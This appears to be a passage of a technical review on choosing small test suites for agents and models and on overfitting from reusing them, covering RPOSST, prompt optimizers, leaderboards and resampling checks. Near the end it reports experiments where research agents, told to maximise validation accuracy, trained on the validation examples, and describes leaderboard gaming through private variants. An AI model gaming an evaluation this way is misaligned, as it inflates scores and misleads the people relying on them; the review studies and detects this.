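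The criterion also loses its ability to distinguish between suites as they grow. In the six-case matrix, cases 1, 3 and 6 with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 reproduce all three full scores. In general, if the full test has only one version, some suite of at most p + 1 cases has no error on p tuning policies. Ten tasks would therefore be enough to reproduce the full scores of the nine desktop agents in the study by Aggarwal and colleagues. That suite could still score a tenth agent inaccurately, so RPOSST is most useful when the tuning policies far outnumber the cases in the suite.

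RPOSST's guarantee also doesn't cover noise in the result matrix, since the method takes the matrix as given. In the racing experiments, each entry was the average of 20 races, which has a standard error of 11 points for evenly matched drivers. Averaging over 46 opponents reduces this to under 2 points, but a suite of two equally weighted opponents still has a standard error of about 8 points. The developer may have to use some of the time saved by running fewer cases to repeat them. With 200 races against each of the two opponents, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points, and the developer would still run fewer than half as many races as on the full test.

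### Arrows, poker and racing cars

Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on three kinds of game. In each, the test cases were opponents.

- Racing Arrows is a toy game about overtaking, which they invented. A leading car and a faster following car each choose an angle. If the angles are close, the leader blocks the follower and wins. Otherwise the car that travels farther wins.
- The poker data came from two annual competitions for computer programs, with 12 agents in 2012 and 15 in 2017.
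- For the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they used 43 versions of one agent, saved at different points of a single training run, and three drivers built into the game.

They held out 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies, chose suites of one to three opponents using only the other policies' results, and measured the score errors on the held-out policies. A held-out policy could still appear in the suite as an opponent. They repeated this for 100 random splits. The full test had four versions, one with equal weights and three that gave increasing weight to hard cases. RPOSST used the 1% CVaR rule, which in the poker experiments meant using the largest error.

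The comparison methods are simpler variants of RPOSST. One minimises the largest error but gives the chosen cases equal weights. Another adds one case at a time and can change the weights only by picking a case more than once. Others guard only against the worst policy or only against the worst version of the full test, and one minimises the average error.

RPOSST had its clearest advantage on the 2017 poker data. In the main comparison, with two cases and 20% of the policies held out, it had noticeably smaller errors than the other methods in the four situations that were hardest to measure. Morrill and colleagues think this is because RPOSST can choose unequal weights. It also did better in the hardest situations in Gran Turismo when the score was the share of races won.

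In Racing Arrows, the minimax rule with equal weights did about as well as RPOSST, and both did much better than the other methods. On the 2012 poker data, RPOSST was one of several methods with similarly low errors. This was also true in a version of Gran Turismo that gave both drivers −1 after a collision, though all the methods had larger errors there. With one or three cases, or with more policies held out, the differences between methods were usually smaller.

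Nearly all the methods that guarded against bad cases beat the one that minimised the average error, so concentrating on the worst case seems to matter more than the details of RPOSST. Guarding against the worst policy usually helped more than guarding against the worst weights. But this comparison is a little one-sided, because the researchers checked the suites on new policies while keeping the same four versions of the full test, and so the same weights, that they had used to build them.

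A larger Racing Arrows experiment had 500 policies in each role. The researchers held out 96% of them, this time including opponents, which left 20 opponents and 20 tuning policies for building the suite. RPOSST was again almost always among the best methods. This setup is closer to that of a developer who has to use one suite to test many later candidates, although the policies still came from the same simple range of angles.

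### The two opponents chosen in Gran Turismo

In the Gran Turismo experiment with 46 policies, RPOSST chose the same two opponents in 90 of the 100 runs, even though each run used a different set of tuning policies. Opponent 41 wins about half of its races, so it divides the field in two. Opponent 16 is weaker, so the best policies almost always beat it, but the worst still lose to it. Results against these two opponents identify policies 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest, the same three that stand out in the full matrix. According to Sony AI, cutting the opponents from 46 to two reduces testing time by a factor of 23.

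Morrill and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage, because a suite that changes from run to run is harder to interpret and reproduce. But other methods were just as consistent and chose different pairs.

| Method | Most frequent pair | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| RPOSST | 41 and 16 | 90 |
| Smallest largest error, equal weights | 41 and 16 | 40 |
| One case at a time | 39 and 32 | 87 |
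| Guards only against the worst policy | 40 and 16 | 92 |
| Smallest average error | 37 and 12 | 5 |

The method with equal weights chose opponents 34 and 9 in another 37 runs, so it chose two pairs about equally often. The trained policies are numbered in order of skill, so opponents 40 and 41 are adjacent in skill, and pairing either one with 16 probably gives a very similar suite. The pair 39 and 32 is quite different. A method can therefore be highly consistent in the pair it chooses even when other pairs are also good, or better.

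The agreement about the three strongest policies is encouraging, but it is a single example, and RPOSST had used most of the 46 policies to choose the suite. One of the three, policy 1, is a built-in driver in an overpowered car. The main comparisons measure score error, not how much a developer would lose by deploying the winner.

The random splits also made the racing test easier than real development. Neighbouring versions from one training run tend to drive alike, and with 20% of the policies held out, almost every held-out version had an immediate neighbour among the tuning policies. A developer usually needs to test versions from later in training, which are better than any in the matrix. Holding out the last part of the run would have tested that case directly.

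### Choosing hard cases instead

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, also use several policies to choose test cases for policies that do not exist yet, but they look for cases that expose common weaknesses. Most tools for finding such cases target one policy, and those cases may be easy for the next. Some may also be impossible to pass, such as a game position in which every move loses.

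Their method is called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection. A test case is a position in a game and a fixed sequence of random events, so it plays out the same way each time. Another program generates the positions, and a set of strong policies plays each of them. The difficulty of a case is the share of these policies that fail it. If all of them fail, the difficulty is zero, because the case may have no solution. With 15 policies, the highest difficulty is therefore 14/15.

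To avoid filling the suite with near-duplicates, the method sorts the cases into a grid and keeps only the hardest case in each cell. One axis measures how much the policies differ in the game states they reach, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their moves.

Betten and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game and ranked them by score. They then assigned the best policies alternately to two sets, one for choosing test cases and one of 20 policies for checking those cases. A policy failed a case if its game ended within ten steps.

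The suites were harder for the 20 separate policies than suites built from the failures of one policy. When the case generator itself was designed to produce generally difficult cases, the average failure rate rose by between 6 percentage points in Space Invaders and 23 in Asterix. When the method only filtered cases from a tool that attacks one policy, it rose by 5 to 17 points. Adding policies to the selection set made the suites harder, but each addition had a smaller effect.

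A suite with a high failure rate is useful for finding faults, but its score is a poor estimate of the score on the full test. In the six-case matrix, the hardest solvable cases are 4 and 6. On these two cases, A and C tie and B scores 0, although B scores 1/2 on the full test. The estimate for B is therefore off by 1/2, while the best equally weighted suites are off by at most 1/6.

Selecting for difficulty alone can also strongly favour one policy. For comparison, Betten and colleagues built suites from the 2,500 hardest cases without using the grid. In Asterix, the 20 separate policies failed about 95% of these cases, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. A developer who ranked the policies on this suite would have seen one far ahead of the rest, although the researchers had picked all 20 because they played the ordinary game well. The difficulty score may contribute to this,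 since it is highest for cases that only one member of the selection set can pass, and such cases suit policies that resemble that member.

With the grid, the passes in Asterix were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies, but in Seaquest a few policies still accounted for a disproportionate share. The grid made little difference in Breakout, where the hardest 2,500 cases were already varied. The grid can therefore remove a severe bias towards one policy, but not reliably, and it was not meant to reproduce the ranking on the full test.

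### Worst-case error without an adversary

Two studies from 2026 also examine worst-case error, but neither uses a game or adjusts the weights of individual cases. In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) use this error only to decide how many cases a language model should run. They take seven models with complete results and draw 10,000 random suites of a given size. For each suite, they record the largest score error among the seven models, then find the level that 95% of the suites stay below. They increase the suite size until one more step lowers this level by less than 1 point. Then they draw one random suite of that size and keep it.

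This procedure reduced MMLU from 14,042 questions to 1,500 and GSM8K from 1,319 to 400. On four models not used to set the sizes, the largest errors were 1.4 points on MMLU and 2.3 on GSM8K. Das and colleagues got the same sizes for both benchmarks when they used only three of the seven models. That makes sense because the cases are a random sample, so the typical error depends mainly on the number of cases and the pass rate, and there is no special reason to expect larger errors on a new kind of model.

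The stopping rule does not limit the error, though. It depends on the step size, which was 50 cases for IFEval (a test of following instructions), 100 for GSM8K and 500 for MMLU. Smaller steps bring smaller gains, so they would make the procedure stop at a smaller suite with larger errors. In one clear failure, a compressed version of the model Phi-4-mini scored 8.2 points lower on a suite of 250 IFEval prompts than on all 541. This gap is more than three standard errors for a random sample of that size, so an unlucky draw probably does not fully explain it.

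Random draws can be much worse when the suite is small. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, looked at suites with 5% or 10% of the cases in a benchmark for coding agents. Even the best simple method, which draws at random within groups of cases with similar past results, had a worst error of up to 14% in a typical draw and up to 35% in the unluckiest.

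Ayyad and colleagues replaced the random draw of test cases with a fixed rule. The rule groups records of an earlier agent's work, using a language model's numerical representation of their text, and picks the cases nearest the centre of each group. This cut the worst error by 38% to 46% compared with an unlucky draw (the worst one in 20), but by only 4% to 11% compared with a typical draw, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding unlucky draws. The rule does not minimise the worst error, which they measure after choosing the cases, so an agent that works very differently from its predecessors could still get a badly wrong score.

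## What happens when one suite is used many times

A developer who has picked a policy usually keeps working on it. They reword the prompt or train the controller a little longer, run the same suite again, and keep the new version if it scores higher. After twenty rounds, they have made twenty decisions based on the same few cases. If long answers happen to score well on one case, each round can make the policy's answers a little longer, even if length doesn't help on the rest of the pool. Because each result influences what the developer tries next, the policy can fit the suite's quirks more closely with each round.

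### A fixed list and a search

Suppose a developer writes down N policies before seeing any results and then runs them all on a random suite of n cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded results strays from its expected value, one policy's score error exceeds ε with a probability of at most 2exp(−2ε²n). Adding this up over the N policies multiplies it by N. With 95% probability, no policy's error is therefore larger than

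√(ln(40N) / 2n).

With 400 cases, this limit is 9.0 points for 16 policies and 11.8 points for 1,600. Having a hundred times as many policies raises the limit by less than 3 points because it grows only with the square root of log N.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the suite to design the policies. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain why a search breaks this assumption: each new policy depends on the earlier scores, and those scores depend on the cases drawn. The developer could instead count every policy that might have come up. With 400 pass/fail cases, a score has 401 possible values, so there are up to 401 possible second policies, 401² possible third ones, and so on. The logarithm of the number of possible policies grows in proportion to the number of rounds k, so the limit grows with √k. Blum and Hardt observe the same growth in the error of ordinary leaderboards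 on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website.

A deliberately silly strategy shows that reusing a suite can do real damage. Suppose the suite has 400 yes/no questions and the developer writes 100 policies that answer by arbitrary fixed rules. Each policy is right on 50% of the pool, but its suite score is typically about 2.5 points higher or lower by chance. The developer reverses the answers of every policy that scored below 50%, which raises the average suite score to 52%, and then combines all the policies by majority vote.

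| Policies tried | Best single policy on the suite | Majority vote on the suite | Either one on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

The best single policy comes from a fixed list, while the vote is a policy that the developer built from the scores. Nobody would build a product this way, but developers often keep the changes that scored well and combine them.

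### Revealing less about the suite

The first remedies limit how much the developer learns from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, managed by an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer can use a working set of cases for any purpose, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set. For each new policy, the algorithm compares the average results on the two sets. If they are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the policy has overfitted the working set, and the developer receives the held-out average with random noise added.

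The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Here the noise hides the influence of any single case, so the developer can't gradually adapt to that case's peculiarities. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of policies the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the number n of held-out cases, as long as it detects overfitting at most on the order of n² times. But this result describes growth for large n, and it guarantees little for a suite of 50 cases.

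The Ladder is simpler. The organiser of a competition sets a step size and shows each team only its best score so far. If the best score is 60% and the step is 5 points, a new policy that scores 64% gets the reply "60%". One that scores 67% gets "65%", because the organiser rounds a new best score to the nearest step. This hides small differences due to luck.

The strategy with the arbitrary policies now fails. Suppose the first policy gets the reply "50%". About 2 in 100 of the others score above 55% by luck, and once one does, the next would need more than 60%. The developer learns which policy reached 55% but almost nothing about the others, and so has no basis for reversing their answers.

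Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions. To do this, they count the possible sequences of policies. With a step of 5 points, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, and the developer's next policy depends only on when the score rose and to what value, so far fewer sequences are possible than with exact scores. They also show that no method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n, even when the list of policies is fixed in advance.

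The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to use for small suites. With 100 submissions, 95% confidence and the most favourable step size, Blum and Hardt's proof limits the error to about 9 points for a suite of 50,000 cases, but only to about 45 points for a suite of 400. The Ladder can do much better in practice. In a simulated attack, Blum and Hardt found that its bias was small, while Kaggle's mechanism quickly became less accurate. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, because the competitors had hardly overfitted.

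### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested reuse on much smaller suites. In their main study, a language model from the Qwen2.5 family follows a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, a model receives the current instruction and four examples of its failures, and writes four new versions. The program runs all four on the suite and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The suite stays the same for 20 rounds, and 600 held-out items measure how good the instructions really are.

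The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run and repeated each setting eight times. The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance, in points. The real gain is the improvement on the held-out items, and the excess is the final suite score minus the held-out accuracy.

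| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 cases | Excess, 16 cases | Real gain, 256 cases | Excess, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final suite score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger suite produced clearly better instructions on TREC but not on the other two tasks, where neither suite led to much real improvement.

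One reason is that most rewrites do harm. In separate runs where every rewrite was also scored on the held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on their predecessor, depending on the model and task. The more harmful changes a loop proposes, the more likely it is that one of them will look good by chance.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

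An obvious response is to demand better evidence before accepting a rewrite. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules over whole runs:

- A significance test (McNemar's) looks only at the cases where the old and new instructions give different results. At the usual 5% level, a rewrite that breaks nothing still has to fix at least five cases.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the suite and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
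- A Bayesian rule discounts the measured gain according to how good rewrites usually are, which the researchers estimated from an earlier pilot run.

If the measurement errors are independent, the Bayesian rule accepts a rewrite when its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the spread of these effects and e is the standard error of the measured gain. In the pilot for the smaller model on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. If e is 8 points, the threshold is about 12 points, so a rewrite has to gain at least two of the 16 cases.

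In single decisions on 16 fresh cases, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by about half a point on average. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better per decision, mainly because it accepted fewer rewrites. Over whole runs that reused a suite of 16 cases, however, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below. Neither average difference is statistically significant, and the study could have missed a benefit smaller than about 3 points.

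The significance test did much worse on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. It accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs, compared with 41 for greedy acceptance, so it rejected the large early improvements along with the lucky rewrites. On Banking77 it accepted no rewrites, which did no harm because hardly any were worth accepting. Whether a strict rule helps or hurts depends on how many good changes there are to find, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

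### Drift and lock-in

Reusing the suite also changes how greedy acceptance behaves. Hu and Tang first consider the case where the developer draws a new suite for every round and every rewrite is equally harmful. Suppose each rewrite is 2 points worse than the current instruction and each measured gain has an independent error of 8 points. At least one of four rewrites then looks better in 87% of rounds. True accuracy falls by an average of 1.7 points per round, even though every accepted change showed a measured gain. With only one rewrite per round, the average loss is 0.8 points. Accuracy falls faster when the developer tries more rewrites per round and more slowly when the suite is larger.

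When a suite is reused, the current instruction keeps any lucky score it got, which can block later rewrites. Suppose an instruction that passes 60% of the pool passed 12 of the suite's 16 cases. A rewrite must pass at least 13 to replace it. The table shows how likely this is if the rewrite's errors are unrelated to those of the current instruction.

| True pass rate of the rewrite | Chance of acceptance, reused suite | Chance of acceptance, new suite for both |
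|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13% | 54% |
| 55% | 3% | 32% |

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It partly substitutes for a stricter rule by stopping most harmful rewrites, but it also stops good ones. Their data fit this explanation without proving it. With 16 cases, the measured gains from rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for a fresh suite.

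In the one setting tested with 64 new cases in every round, the loop accepted about twice as many rewrites but had a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This was an exploratory comparison with three runs per method, and the runs with new cases also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that new cases in every round lead to a better policy.

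### Two widely used prompt optimizers

The same overstatement appears in existing tools. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt after examining its failures on training examples, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which serves as the suite. Hu and Tang ran it with newer Qwen models, again with 600 held-out items. After 1,000 evaluations with a 16-case suite, the gains measured on the suite were 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 cases, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

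GEPA's final prompts were about equally good with either suite, though. Each new prompt takes 16 evaluations on the small suite and 256 on the large one, so the small suite allows a much longer search. In runs with 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 prompts with the small suite and 9 with the large one. A developer with a fixed number of evaluations may therefore lose nothing by searching with a small suite, as long as nobody relies on the final score from that suite.

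MIPROv2 gave a different result. It writes its candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. The two suite sizes had practically the same instructions to choose from, so a longer search could not make up for the small suite's noise. On TREC, the real gain was 5.8 points with 16 cases and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, the prompts appeared to gain 5 points on the small suite but were really 1.6 points worse than the starting one.

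A separate check corrects the reported gain with few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang ran the starting instruction and the one each loop had reached after 19 rounds on 64 items that had played no part in the selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses with a 16-case suite. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. However, the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a check on 64 items can expose a grossly inflated score but can't reliably confirm a small improvement. They estimate that a developer would need a few hundred items for that.

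### Overfitting or a faulty measurement?

Agents that carry out machine learning research face the same problem on a larger scale. They write a program, measure its predictions on validation data, and revise it many times. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that, in past Kaggle competitions, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if their final submissions had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this finding.

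This gap probably overestimates the combined effect of all the flaws in the validation score. A submission picked for its test score and then judged by that same score benefits from luck on the test, so some gap would remain even with a perfect validation method.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also doubt that overfitting was the main cause. In the earlier systems, agents could split the data differently each time and calculate their own scores. An easy split could make a poor program look good, and in one case a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. AIRA2 divides the data once, hides the answers and calculates every score in a separate environment. It uses 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% only to pick the final program. The last step is therefore a choice from a fixed list, as in the kernel search of Suwandi and colleagues.

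With this protocol, the main measure, an agent's percentile rank among the human competitors, rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. Without the protocol, it stayed at about 56. The protocol changes several things at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which one matters most. But picking the final program with the heavily reused data worked almost as well as picking it with the untouched data, and test performance kept rising either way. If the agents had seriously overfitted the reused data, picking with the untouched data should have worked clearly better.

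### Evidence that reuse can be harmless

Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years without the overfitting that theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known test, in which Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Another 2019 study, of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

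Bertran and colleagues suggest an explanation based on compression. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a batch size. If a short message describes the whole strategy, it can't contain much information about the chance features of the validation set. Suppose there are M possible messages, fixed before anyone sees the data, and each leads to one policy. The search can then end in at most M different policies, so the limit for a fixed list applies with M in place of N.

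They tested this with research agents on eight tasks, including image classification and training a small language model. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another program summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the model from only this summary and the training data. The new model matched the original to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the search had found an improvement. An agent given an empty summary reached only the level of the first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

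In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far, as in a Ladder with one-bit replies. On held-out data, its models were as good as or slightly better than those of agents that saw exact scores. Apparently, the useful differences between strategies were large enough to detect from yes-or-no answers.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support. It compared six research agents on 18 tasks. One agent simply keeps every code change that improves the validation score. Its average improvement on held-out tests was 0.192 on a common scale, almost the same as the 0.193 achieved by the best agent, which uses a complicated tree search. But the measure counts any result below the starting point as zero, so it would hide cases where reuse made a model worse.

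### What separates the two sets of results

The size of the suite explains much of the difference. The validation sets in the compression experiments had at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's had 16 to 256. Bertran and colleagues calculate a limit on the error of the seventh best-so-far model in their one-bit Ladder, with at most 50 models and seven improvements. At 95% confidence over the whole run, the limit is 4.7 points with 5,000 cases. The same formula gives 21 points with 256 cases and 83 points with 16, which is too loose to be useful.

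Short descriptions do little to prevent inflated scores on such small suites. Hu and Tang's models had to keep their instructions under 120 words, and each run produced at most about 80 rewrites. If 80 instructions all truly pass 60% of the pool and have independent errors, the best one scores about 30 points too high on 16 cases and less than 2 points too high on 5,000. A number between 1 and 80 is enough to identify the luckiest instruction, so the strategy is highly compressible even though its score on the small suite is badly wrong.

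The studies also measure different things. On the new image test sets, the ranking stayed largely the same even though the scores dropped. Hu and Tang mainly measured how far the reported score was too high. A single run can produce both an inflated score and a real improvement. With 16 cases on TREC, the smaller model's final score was 17 points too high, but its instructions had still improved by 14 points.

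The size of the real improvements matters as well. If good ideas add 10 points and the standard error is below 1 point, as it is with 5,000 cases, luck rarely decides which idea survives. Luck can easily decide when a developer polishes an already good prompt on a small suite, because the real gains are small and the standard error is large. When Hu and Tang started from a competent instruction, loops with 16 cases showed average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points.

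This account has not been tested directly. Bertran and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation set in their ordinary runs, so nobody knows at what size their agents would begin to overfit. The Qwen loops rewrote instructions, whereas the research agents trained whole models, and the two kinds of search may differ in other ways too.

### Training towards a known suite

In all these experiments, the search could exploit the suite only through its scores. A developer who can read the cases can also patch the policy until it passes them, which is an example of causal Goodhart. Hu and Tang guarded against this in their main study by drawing the failures they showed the model from a separate set of 256 examples.

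Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked the problem by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation accuracy no matter what. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which increased the benefit of memorising. The agents often trained directly on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

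The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the models from summaries of up to 128 tokens. A summary that short can hold advice such as "use a larger network" but not the answers to thousands of questions. Treating a failure to reproduce the validation result as a sign of overfitting caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. This was an extreme setting, and the effect might be much harder to detect when a developer lets a few test cases influence the training data.

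A larger suite protects less against memorisation than against luck. A policy that has memorised the answers to all 5,000 questions in a suite scores 100%, as does one that has memorised all 16 answers in a smaller suite, and neither score shows how the policy would do on other questions.

### Many private variants

Adversarial Goodhart can occur on a public leaderboard even if model suppliers never see the cases. Suppose a supplier privately tests 16 variants of a model on a suite of 400 cases and publishes only the best result. If every variant has a true pass rate of 60% on the pool and any two disagree on 30% of the cases, the best one scores more than 63% on average. A rival that submits a single model with a true pass rate of 62% will usually rank below it.

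The Ladder does not automatically prevent this. In its simplest form, each team has its own displayed score, so a supplier with many accounts gets many separate replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a theoretical study, finds that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so sixteen accounts would require roughly sixteen times as many cases. Blum and Hardt describe a more cautious form that keeps one Ladder for each place in the ranking and doesn't depend on who submitted what.

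Private testing can also have a legitimate purpose. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, so the supplier has found a better model, though luck also raised its score. But a supplier allowed to test 16 variants has an advantage over one allowed to test a single model, and readers can't correct the published score for luck unless they know how many variants the supplier tested.

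The supplier can also learn from the rejected variants' scores which changes help on the leaderboard, and use that to train the next sixteen. Hiding the questions makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. For example, the majority vote of arbitrary policies reached 79% using only the scores of 400 submissions.

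## How to detect that a ranking depends on the chosen cases

Policy C scores 2/2 on the suite {3, 5} from the six-case matrix, but that score doesn't show that C would lose on the full test. To find out, a developer needs results from policies that played no part in picking the suite, from other suites drawn from the same pool, or from unused cases. Resampling the suite takes only a little computing time, whereas using fresh cases requires someone to run the policies on them. Each check can miss some problems, so a suite can pass several and still rank the wrong policy first.

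### Policies that came later

One check is to choose the suite using the results of some policies and measure its errors on others. The developer needs full results for both groups. A random split makes the check too easy, as in the Gran Turismo experiment. Splitting the policies by date is closer to real use, where the candidates come after the suite.

Ayyad and colleagues split the runs of coding agents this way. Their tasks ask an agent to fix a real issue in a software project, and the runs come from three collections:

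- 45 runs of one agent, OpenHands with the model Qwen3-Coder, in which only chance differs between runs
- six runs of OpenHands with different models and settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025
- seven runs of five different agent frameworks on the same 500 tasks

Six or seven runs are few, so for the last two collections the researchers built 1,000 artificial pools of 250 tasks each. The earliest agent's pass rate on these pools ranged from 10% to 90%.

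With a window of two, they picked a suite from the results of each pair of runs and tested it on every run after both. Six runs give 15 pairs. Five of these include the last run, which leaves no later run to test on, so ten splits remain. They repeated this for every possible window size.

The table gives the typical score error in points. "Balanced" suites contain random samples from groups of tasks that past runs passed equally often. "Typical" suites contain the tasks from the same groups on which the agent's recorded behaviour was closest to the group's average.

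| Change and suite size | Random | Balanced | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10% of tasks | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| New model, 30% of tasks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| New framework, 10% of tasks | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| New framework, 30% of tasks | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Balancing cut the random suites' error by 51% when the same agent ran again, by about 32% when the model changed, and by about 41% when the framework changed. Past results are less useful once the agent changes, and a check on reruns alone would not have shown this. The extra benefit of typical tasks was also less robust. With 10% of the tasks, they lowered the average error by a further 11.4% for new models but only 3.1% for new frameworks.

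The 1,000 pools provide less evidence than 1,000 independent pools would, because any two share half their tasks on average and all of them rely on the same few runs. With a window of two, GPT-5 is a test run in all ten splits and accounts for half of the 20 comparisons. The study therefore covers many mixtures of tasks but very few new agents.

Ayyad and colleagues also measured error in scores rather than in ranking, so an error common to all the later agents counts against a suite even though it doesn't change the winner. The same splits could be used to test the ranking by comparing the suite's winner among the later runs with the true winner, but only six of the ten splits have at least two later runs, so this would need a longer history. No date split can show how accurate a suite will be after a bigger jump in ability than any on record.

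### Keeping the final check out of the search

A policy is no longer held out once somebody uses its result to improve the method. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports that the resulting bias can be as large as the differences between the learning algorithms that researchers want to compare.

Nested validation avoids the bias by treating the whole search as part of the method:

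1. Set some policies aside.
2. Use the others to make every choice, including the selection method, the size of the suite and the prediction formula. Further splits among these policies can guide the search.
3. Fix everything, then measure the error on the policies from step 1.
4. Repeat with other policies set aside, and average the errors.

Bowyer and colleagues ran a random search among 10,000 suites. For each suite, they fitted a prediction formula to 75% of the tuning models, and they kept the suite with the smallest error on the other 25%. They then measured that suite's error on separate test models. If versions of a model differed only in temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, they kept them all on the same side of the split.

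With 30 tuning models, only about eight determine which of the 10,000 suites wins. Suppose all the suites are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On a new model, each suite is off by 3.2 points on average. But on the eight models that determined the winner, the winning suite is typically off by only about 0.8 points. A developer who reported 0.8 would understate the suite's error on new models by a factor of four.

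In cua-speedrun, the seventh model served as this kind of outer check and showed that the search had failed. Gusev and Zaytsev have no such check on their choice of dataset description. They describe each dataset in several ways, six for time series, and report each selection strategy with the description that worked best. Random selection has no such setting to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours the other strategies.

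If the result matrix is complete, nested validation needs more computing but no new test runs. However, it measures how well the procedure works on average. Each repetition may pick a different suite, so the final suite can be better or worse than that average. With only nine agents, as in cua-speedrun, the estimate is also very noisy.

### Resampling and dropping cases

Even without full results for new candidates, the developer can test how much their ranking depends on individual cases. In the bootstrap, the developer draws a new suite of the same size from the existing one with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The developer repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often the top-ranked candidate changes.

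For example, in a suite of 50 tasks, the leader might pass six that the runner-up fails and fail four that the runner-up passes, for a lead of two tasks, or 4 percentage points. The runner-up would then come first in about a quarter of the resamples, counting a tie as half.

Another test is to find the smallest number of cases whose removal changes the winner. Here, dropping two of the leader's six tasks produces a tie, and dropping a third puts the runner-up ahead. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) applies this test to people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

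When policies are ranked by a plain average, the share of cases that must be dropped to erase a lead is about equal to the lead, however long the suite is. A small share therefore doesn't show that the lead is due to chance. Removing the right 4% of 5,000 cases erases a 4-point lead, but chance would almost never produce such a lead between equal policies. Dropping cases is most informative when the cases that erase the lead have something in common. If they all involve the same website, the winner depends on how much that website should count.

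Both tests use only the cases in the suite, so they can't detect a bias that all those cases share. On {3, 5}, C is the sole winner in half of the bootstrap resamples, and the rest end in a tie for first place. The result for A on {1, 3} is the same, even though A is the best policy and C is not.

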